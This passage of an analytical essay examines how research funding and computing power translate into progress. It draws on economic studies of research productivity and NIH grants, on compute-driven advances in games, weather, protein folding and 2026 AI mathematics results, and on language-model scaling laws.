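A programme can also miss its deadline and succeed later. The National Ignition Facility's managers aimed, by 2012, to get more energy out of fusion than the laser put in, but they fell far short. The laboratory kept improving its targets and laser, and succeeded ten years later. A sceptic in 2009 would have been right to predict that it wouldn't succeed within five years, but wrong to predict that it never would.

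## Statistical studies of what research funding buys

Economists look beyond single programmes such as Apollo by following whole industries for decades or comparing thousands of grants. But they mostly have to measure patents, papers and crop yields, which are very different from an advance like the transformer.

### Eighteen times the researchers for the same progress

The best-known of these studies, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), tested whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a fixed percentage rate. It defined research productivity as the yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and 40 years later it takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

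Companies publish their research budgets more often than their headcounts, so Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated men. If that average is $50,000, a company that spends $100 million counts as having 2,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money bought equipment.

Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace, about 35 percent a year, held from 1971 to 2014, while the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its starting level. The factor depends on whose spending one counts. It is 8 for just the research most relevant to chip density and 347 for Intel alone. But Intel did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so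 its figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

Other fields follow the same pattern. Yields of the main US crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, according to the magazine Asterisk, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold and productivity growth has fallen by a little less than half, so research productivity, the ratio of growth to effort, has fallen 41-fold.

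These figures depend on the assumption that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, meaning that λ is 1 in the idea production function. If λ is 0.5, the 18-fold rise in chip researchers counts as a fourfold rise in useful effort, and research productivity fell by a factor of four.

### Why both sides can cite Moore's law

Money kept Moore's law going for more than 40 years, as people who use the resource argument can point out, but sceptics are also right that exponentially rising effort produced only a steady rate of progress.

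Chip density that doubles every two years grows about three million-fold in 43 years. Research effort rose 18-fold over those 21 or so doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. According to the idea production function, if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, it would have needed about 250 years to reach the density of 2014 with λ at 1, or about 95 years with λ at 0.5. By either estimate, the extra spending brought those chips forward by at least half a century.

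Chip research grew to 18 times its 1971 effort but didn't make progress any faster. Chip engineers also had an unusually clear task. They knew they wanted smaller transistors, could measure their success, and were improving a manufacturing process that already worked. Many modest improvements added up to a smooth trend. Continual learning may need one large idea, and nobody knows how many doublings of research effort it would take to find it.

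The percentage measure also makes progress look harder than an absolute measure would. An engineer in 2014 helped add far more transistors to each chip than an engineer in 1971 did. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. The percentage measure suits barriers that can be overcome by making AI, say, a hundred times more efficient, but it is much less useful for those that require a particular insight.

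### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth, which could mislead them. In an example from Asterisk, plant breeders keep producing better seeds, but farmers don't buy them. Yields would stagnate and measured research productivity would fall, even though the breeders were as good at their work as ever.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by counting patents. It matches patents to US companies of every size from 1977 to 2021, then looks separately at how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth in sales per worker.

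Researchers have found that companies now get more patents per research dollar than in the 1970s. The same is true of breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. In the late 1970s, a company that doubled its research spending typically got about 20 percent more patents, compared with about 39 percent more by the mid-2010s. These are correlations, and even the later figure is far below the 100 percent that proportional returns would give.

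The link between patents and growth also held steady, but the growth that companies had in common, whatever their own patents, declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. The Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, lists other possible causes in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, including slower growth in the labour force and large companies that use political connections to hold back competitors.

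Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a similar conclusion about US manufacturing, estimating that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why companies keep raising their research budgets if research productivity is falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, and why managers hardly mention the decline. Their explanation for weak overall growth is that companies make each other's work obsolete faster. Nokia, for example, gave up developing cheap smartphones once Apple and Google had better products. Research can therefore pay off for the company that does it but add less to overall growth, because much of that company's gain comes at the expense of others.

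Economists also object to the count of effective researchers. Dividing research spending by the income of an average graduate overstates the number of researchers if scientists' pay has risen faster than other graduates' pay. This can explain only a little of the chip result, because chip engineers' pay would have had to rise 18-fold relative to other graduates' to explain all of it. Fort and colleagues also cite Ekerdt and Wu's suggestion that average productivity may fall for a time when research expands and draws in people less suited to it. Bloom and colleagues think their measure already allows for this, since less talented researchers earn less and so add less to the total.

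The dispute remains open, partly because neither side observes ideas directly. Growth depends on much besides research, and many important ideas never become patents. Fort and colleagues accept that unpatented ideas could be getting harder to find. The transformer's inventors published their design openly, and a patent count would reflect little of its importance. The chip result is the hardest to dismiss, because engineers measure density directly on the chip.

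### Lucky funding and the patents that followed

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of medical research, to separate the effect of money from funders' preference for promising fields.

Expert committees score the proposals in their area of science. Each of the NIH's institutes, most of which cover a disease or part of the body, then funds its proposals in order of rank until the money runs out. Proposals just above the cut-off are about as good as those just below it. If a research area has ten proposals near the cut-off, one would expect the institute to fund five. If it happens to fund seven, the area gets a windfall of two grants, or about $3.2 million at the average grant size. Azoulay and colleagues checked that windfalls were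 unrelated to an area's earlier or later funding, as they should be if they are due to luck.

Each extra $10 million of funding led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. This is good evidence that the money itself produced results, although the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from about zero to 5.3. In the preferred estimate, 10 percent more funding raised patents by about 4.4 percent. Other versions of the analysis gave figures as high as 8.7 percent, so the study doesn't settle how quickly returns diminish.

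Few of these patents led to a treatment. An extra $10 million produced only about 0.08 patents on drugs that had reached late-stage trials or the market, or roughly one for every $125 million. The results were also slow to arrive. Only a fifth of the grants awarded in the early 1980s had supported research that contributed to a patent within ten years, compared with nearly two fifths of those awarded in the early 1990s.

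At least half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH had funded. For instance, a study of cell division paid for by the cancer institute might help someone working on ageing. This complicates the conversion premise for both sides. A company that spends heavily on continual learning may solve a different problem instead. Sceptics also can't assume that continual learning will remain unsolved just because most of the money goes elsewhere.

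Individual grants look less effective. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared successful and unsuccessful NIH applicants and found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication. A likely reason is that good scientists who miss one grant often find money elsewhere. If so, the comparison understates how much the field would lose without the funding.

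### The cost of changing topic

Anyone who proposes hiring many researchers to remove a barrier assumes that researchers will switch to the new problem. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how much it takes to get them to switch. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

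Myers also looked at which scientists chose to apply, how much money was on offer and how close the topic was to their earlier work, and estimated from this that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in funding to change the content of their research by 30 percent. That is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the published version of the study, adds that targeted funding may still be worth its cost because the scientists who apply for it tend to be more productive.

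AI companies could easily afford this. Persuading 1,000 scientists at $4 million each would cost $4 billion, about half of one percent of what five technology companies may spend on infrastructure and equipment in 2026. The comparison is loose because a grant pays for a laboratory, while a company can offer a salary that the scientist keeps. A 30 percent change is also much smaller than the move from neurobiology to machine learning. A company can pay a neurobiologist to make that move, but money can do little to shorten the years of learning that follow.

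### Higher pay for the same scientists

Extra money may also go towards higher pay for people who were already doing the research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that salaries make up most research spending and that the number of scientists can't grow quickly. When the US government spent more on research, scientists' pay rose significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work mattered for defence. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, notes that mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise.

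Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Government funding also makes scientists more expensive for companies that receive none of it, so those companies do less research.

If a company raises its budget for research salaries by 50 percent but competition for staff pushes pay up by 20 percent, its staff grows by only 25 percent. If λ is 0.5, research goes about 12 percent faster. Higher pay should eventually attract more people into the field, but training them takes years, so someone who expects AGI within five years can't count on most of them.

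### The doubling of the NIH budget

In the late 1990s members of Congress from both parties wanted to double the NIH's budget over ten years. The government did it in five, from 1998 to 2003, and then held the budget roughly flat. Costs kept rising, so by 2007 the budget bought about 11 percent less research than at its peak, according to Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*. Their figures for the NIH's main type of research grant show what happened to applicants:

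| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from new investigators | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Grants to new investigators | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to previously funded scientists | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |

While the budget doubled, the number of these grants rose by only 19 percent, so most of the extra money must have gone into larger grants, higher costs or other programmes. By 2006 the NIH was awarding fewer of these grants than before the doubling began. The number of applications had kept growing, and the success rate of previously funded scientists fell from 35 percent in 2003 to 24 percent in 2006.

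Laboratories had used the money to hire many more postdocs, researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates, while the number of senior scientists leading projects hardly changed. When growth stopped, there were too few permanent posts for the postdocs. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of this larger group to do so.

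Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that doubling the NIH's budget increased scientific output. US laboratories' biomedical publications kept growing at about the same rate as before. This doesn't prove the money was wasted, because it may have improved the quality of research rather than the quantity, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. Six years was also too short to judge the effect on medicine, given how long NIH grants take to contribute to patents.

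The speed of the increase probably reduced its value. Building five laboratories at once is likely to cause more than five times as much disruption as building one. If disruption grows with the square of the expansion, adding five laboratories in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while adding one a year for five years causes a total of 5. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend increasing research budgets gradually. An AI company that expects a race to end within a few years may not want to wait, but it should then expect less research per dollar.

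In Statecraft's interview *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, a former research official says that the success rate for grant applications fell from 60 percent in the 1950s to 10 percent in 2025 because the number of scientists grew faster than the money. The official blames the competition for a shift towards safe, incremental projects. More funding can therefore leave a field with more researchers who are less willing to try the unusual ideas that overcoming a hard barrier may require.

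### From average results to a particular date

On average, more money buys more research results, usually with diminishing returns. Forecasting when a particular barrier will be overcome also requires knowing how hard it is, and these studies can't measure that.

Suppose a solution to continual learning could arrive at any time, with an average wait of 20 years at present spending. The chance of getting it within five years is 22 percent. Suppose spending then rises tenfold. If breakthroughs respond to money as weakly as companies' patents did in the late 1970s, the chance rises to 37 percent. If they respond more strongly, as patents did in the mid-2010s, it rises to 53 percent. If they increase in proportion to spending, it rises to 92 percent.

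All of these figures assume an average wait of 20 years. If the average is 100 years, the chance starts at 5 percent, and a tenfold increase raises it to only 14 percent with the mid-2010s response. Sceptics and proponents often disagree about this starting point, and it can't be determined from a count of patents. Funding may also affect patents differently from rare breakthroughs, and few of the companies and research areas in these studies had tenfold budget increases.

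### When AI does the research

All these studies measured research by people, and some of the obstacles they found are specific to people. A company can switch a copy of an AI model to a new topic without refitting a laboratory or putting anyone's career at risk. It can also add copies as quickly as it can get chips, without waiting for universities to train more researchers. But Goolsbee's effect could reappear in the price of chips. If factories can't expand fast enough, part of any extra spending will go to chipmakers through higher prices.

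The rising difficulty of research is more likely to persist, because making a transistor smaller involves the same physics whoever designs it. But part of the difficulty may come from human limits. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now get their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn before they can add anything new. An AI model that has already learned most of a field's literature may avoid much of that delay.

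The Economic Innovation Group argues that if Fort and colleagues are right, millions of AI researchers might produce a great many ideas without a large rise in productivity, because other obstacles would still limit growth. That would matter a great deal for the economy but much less for the date of AGI. A company that solved continual learning in its own laboratory would have overcome that barrier even if other businesses took a decade to use the result.

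Extrapolation is the largest problem, because AI could increase research labour a thousandfold, far beyond anything in these data. If results respond to research labour as the NIH patents responded to funding in the study's preferred estimate, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise results about 21-fold. With the highest of the study's other estimates, results would rise more than 400-fold.

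## What computing power has achieved in games, weather forecasting, biology and mathematics

Computing power has grown by far more than a thousandfold since programmers wrote the first chess programs and weather models around 1950. Fields that have used computers since then show what very large increases in computing power can achieve.

### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, where companies use computers to map underground rock from echoes. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement, depending on the field. But to keep improving at a steady rate, each field needed exponentially more compute.

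Thompson and colleagues found that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the results in these five fields, whereas economists usually assume a power law, in which each doubling of an input multiplies the output by the same factor. Suppose ten doublings of compute, about a thousandfold increase, improve a result from 1 to 8. The next ten would raise it to 15 under the pattern they found, compared with 64 under a power law.

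A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and even a program that skips hopeless lines does roughly six times as much work to look one move further ahead. The work also grows quickly in weather models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions makes eight times as many and requires time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. Small errors in a forecast double every couple of days, so halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only about a couple of days.

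The pattern depends partly on the unit of measurement. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. Each 50-point gain therefore multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.33, so if every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points, the odds grow as a power of computing power.

It is also hard to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Computers and programs improved over the same decades, so a statistical comparison can attribute gains to faster computers that came from better programs. Running an old chess program on a new computer, and a new program on an old one, gives a cleaner comparison. Even then the two causes overlap, because programmers adopt some methods only once computers are fast enough to use them.

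If we know how many doublings of compute a goal requires, the wait depends on how fast compute doubles. Suppose a chess program is 500 points below the champion and gains 50 points per doubling. It needs ten doublings, which take 20 years if compute doubles every two years but five if compute quadruples every year. Rapid growth in AI spending could bring such a goal many years closer, as long as the growth lasts and the same method keeps working.

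A new method can shorten the wait even more. In the early 2010s, Go programs chose moves by playing out many random continuations of a game, and they played like strong amateurs. Many experts thought it would take another decade for a program to beat the best professionals. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016, using neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves. AlphaGo also needed a lot of compute, but the older method would probably have achieved much less with the same amount.

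### Two routes to protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years, so scientists have long wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence. They have tried two very different ways of doing this with computers.

One way to work out how a protein folds is to simulate the physics. A program calculates the forces between the atoms, moves each atom slightly and repeats. Each step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes about 500 billion steps.

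Two projects set out to supply the compute. Folding@home, which Stanford researchers started in 2000, divides protein simulations among volunteers' computers. In 2020, after the pandemic attracted many new volunteers, the network passed a billion billion operations per second, faster than any supercomputer at the time. D. E. Shaw Research built Anton, a supercomputer with chips designed specifically for these simulations. In 2011 the company's scientists reported simulating twelve small proteins folding into roughly the correct shapes. Each had at most 80 amino acids, whereas a typical human protein has about 400.

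AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, learns from known protein structures instead of simulating the folding. It also compares related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in the folded shape.

In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold entered a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Its median score on the hardest targets was 87 out of 100, up from a best median score of about 40 in 2016.

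DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. At a typical cloud price of $1 per core-hour, the run would cost roughly $34,000, not counting salaries or earlier experiments. At its peak, Folding@home could perform the same number of operations in about two hours.

The most expensive resource behind AlphaFold was data. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures in a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971, mostly with government money. If each structure cost $100,000, a common estimate, the archive cost $17 billion, about 500,000 times as much as the final training run. The archive held fewer than a hundred structures in 1980, so AlphaFold's method could not have worked then with any amount of compute.

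A shortage of compute therefore limited the teams simulating physics much more than the team that learned from data. A barrier that looks like a shortage of compute may be a shortage of data or ideas, because another method may need far less compute. This partly supports the resource argument, since public money paid for the data. But collecting the data took five decades, and most of the scientists who received the money were studying particular proteins, not preparing to train a neural network.

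The simulations are still useful because AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished structure but provides little information about how the protein folds or moves, which Folding@home and Anton were built to study.

Weather forecasters have since made a similar change. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about 40 years of weather records. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and it was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on about 90 percent of measures. But scientists had produced those records by running a physics-based model on past observations, so GraphCast depended on a large amount of earlier computing.

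### Hundreds of mathematical results in one day

AI made only modest progress on open mathematical problems in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched the best known solutions to 36. One of the mathematicians said that an expert might have obtained any of the results in a few months.

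Progress was much faster in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results.

The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

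OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took roughly as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If the failed attempts used as much compute, the total was equivalent to about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family of results. This excludes the compute used to train the model.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single AI agent produced nearly all the results from a single prompt. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the results on the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture were exceptions, and people edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read.

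The Navier–Stokes problem took far more resources. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites a report in The Guardian that OpenAI used 10,000 AI systems and spent $15 million on it. The $15 million is 15 times the prize, but about 0.002 percent of what the five biggest spenders on AI plan to invest in 2026.

Important details are still secret. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families but didn't name the model. It gave the compute in hours of ChatGPT Pro use, which outsiders can't easily convert into dollars or operations.

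### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It implies precise limits on how irregularly prime numbers are spread.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof found with Claude.

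The final push to prove the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks, from 6 October, the day OpenAI released a proof of a weaker version, to 16 November. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians already had a proof of a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, but one of its main tools had no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to the right setting for the real one. Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end and suggested the step that Alpöge found most astonishing.

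According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who had dreamed of solving this problem since university. It is unclear whether Claude would have succeeded alone or with a less skilled partner. Alpöge didn't disclose how much compute the work took, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) treats the missing compute figure as central to the story. The post argues that with enough computing power, resources and expert guidance, AI will eventually solve most or all of the important open problems in mathematics. This version of the resource argument is limited to mathematics and, by including expert guidance, allows for human ideas that compute may not replace.

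The proof does not look like a routine calculation. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in March 2026 that the problem probably needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In October he guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come by 2050.

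Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the weaker version, but his first impression was that the full proof was completely different. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes him calling it "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

### A limit that no budget can remove

On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) grows with n, and it is 3 for the method taught in school. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the example of n = 1,024, for which the school method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications and a 1969 method takes about 282 million. Under the new theorem, any method needs at least half of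 n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, about 3 million for this size.

An OpenAI manuscript from October had already shown that methods could get arbitrarily close to 9/4, so the November proof had to show that they can't go below it. The proof starts from a different problem, checking whether a list contains repeats. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that any faster way to multiply matrices could be used to combine many list-checking networks into one that is smaller than another part of the proof allows, so no faster way can exist.

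An unnamed internal model wrote the paper, and OpenAI has published a computer-checked version for methods that don't use division. Volker Strassen, who found the 1969 method, proved a few years later that division can't lower the exponent for ordinary numbers, so leaving it out makes no difference in that case.

Most experts had expected the exponent to be 2, according to IFLScience. AI removed one barrier, ignorance of the exponent, by proving that no method can achieve 2. A funder who believed the experts could have spent any amount looking for such a method without finding one.

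### What these results say about money and insight

These mathematical results are strong evidence that money and compute can overcome barriers that seemed to need rare human insight. They also give unexpected support to the conversion premise, because AI companies had spent most of their money on better general models, not on particular problems, yet those models solved hundreds of problems. In August a sceptic could have correctly said that nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but would have been wrong to conclude that a proof was decades away.

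However, the results don't show how often scientific barriers in general can be overcome. OpenAI's 372 families came from about 4,000 problems, so most attempts probably failed. Mathematicians had also precisely stated famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis long before AI solved them, and finding a precise question can be a large part of research. The companies haven't shown how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better training methods.

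### Why cheap checking matters

A computer can check a formal proof however it was found. Companies can therefore train a model by giving it huge numbers of problems, checking its answers automatically and reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct ones. In 2025 the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel, in *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, that models trained this way could reach expert human performance "given the right feedback loop". Douglas thought researchers had by then shown this conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming.

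Cheap checking also makes it useful to try many times. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, a thousand independent attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give more than 99 percent. But someone still has to recognise the correct answer. The table shows what happens if a model makes 1,000 attempts, one of them is correct, and an automatic check always accepts the correct one but also accepts some wrong ones:

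| Wrong answers accepted | Answers left for an expert to read | Chance that an accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 50% |
| 1% | 11 | 9% |
| 10% | 101 | 1% |

If an expert takes a week to judge each answer, a check that wrongly accepts 10 percent leaves about two years of reading. With no automatic check, the expert would need about 19 years. More compute would produce more attempts, but the expert would also have more answers to judge.

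In mathematics, the check is often Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes proofs and uses Lean to check each step and find where an attempt goes wrong. The agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Writing proofs in Lean used to be slow. Major proofs needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details, according to Computational Complexity (2026). Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has more than 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent programs checked it in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Experts still had to confirm that the code stated the right hypothesis and assumed nothing improper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups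 confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they did so within a day.

In mathematics, AI has made answers easier to find and also easier to check, because it can write proofs in a form that computers can verify. The same could happen in other fields, so work that is hard to check today may not stay that way.

The October release shows the value of such checks. Qubit's *A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided Lean proofs for the main results of 162 of the 722 papers. The company later withdrew three papers, all from a group of papers without Lean proofs, because of a sign error.

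A Lean check shows that a proof is correct but doesn't help anyone understand the proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complaining that the Riemann proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all.

Human readers may also miss important ideas. While reading OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one step contained a major result on a question about the size of computer circuits that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced it, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

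People disagree about how far success in mathematics will carry over to other work. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. The newsletter *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that these abilities don't extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

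Continual learning falls between these cases. A researcher can check within hours whether a small model keeps an old skill while learning a new one, and can use compute to test many learning rules this way. Checking whether a model can learn a profession over a year takes much longer. Progress could be fast if the quick tests predict the results of the slow one well, but compute can't guarantee that they do.

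### A drug that still needs years of testing

The body's response to a drug is much harder to check than a proof. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Its software identified a protein to target in 2019, and the company had a molecule ready for further testing about 18 months later. A trial with 71 patients gave encouraging results, published in 2025. In September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

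The whole process would then take about eleven years. If better AI had found the target and the molecule instantly, it would have saved only about 18 months. More funding could shorten some of the rest by paying for more hospitals to recruit patients or by allowing the next trial to start sooner. But the disease usually progresses over months or years, so doctors have to wait to see whether the drug slows it.

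A larger budget can raise a project's chance of success more easily than it can make success come sooner. A company can take several different drugs into Phase 3 trials at once, much as the Manhattan Project funded rival methods, but patients still have to wait for the trials to finish.

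## Experiments on what extra compute does for AI models

Extra compute affects AI models directly, whereas it can't speed up a drug trial. Researchers can measure its effect by training many models and changing one thing at a time. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of the resource argument. Most of them use models far smaller than the best ones, because few researchers can afford to train a large model repeatedly.

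### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a text. Researchers measure its error, or loss, by how little probability it gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5 percent (e^−3), and a loss of 2 means about 14 percent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss depends on scale. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the networks' shape, but took all the training text from the same collection and kept most passages to 1,024 tokens. Shape had little effect, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss only slightly. The loss depended much more on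 size, data and compute, and it fell along a smooth curve as all three grew together.

For compute, the curve was a power law:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which cuts it by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Ten times the compute would lower a model's loss from 3 to about 2.7 and raise the typical probability it gives to the right token from 5 to 7 percent.

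This formula can't hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word follows "my favourite colour is". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, allowed for this with a different formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the other constants from more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. A larger model shrinks the middle term, and more data shrinks the last one. If a company has run out of data, training a larger model does not shrink the last term, however much compute the company buys.

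Researchers get higher exponents when they fit only the reducible error, the part above E. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 and give 0.154 as the value from the 2022 experiments. The differences look small but have large consequences:

| Exponent | Cut in reducible error from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve it | Years at 4× a year |
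|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (counts the whole loss as reducible) | 11% | 1,000,000× | 10 |
| 0.093 | 19% | 1,700× | 5.4 |
| 0.154 | 30% | 90× | 3.2 |

The higher exponents apply to a smaller quantity, the reducible error, which is the loss minus E. If a model's loss is 2.1 and E is 1.7, halving the reducible error lowers the loss to 1.9, a fall of about 10 percent.

Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected an expensive mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised a company with ten times as much compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's 2022 experiments showed that model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for every model, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

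To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and learned from more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. However, the team had to train hundreds of other models to find the rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later questioned some of the fitted numbers and their margins of error.

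### How a small fall in error can bring a new ability

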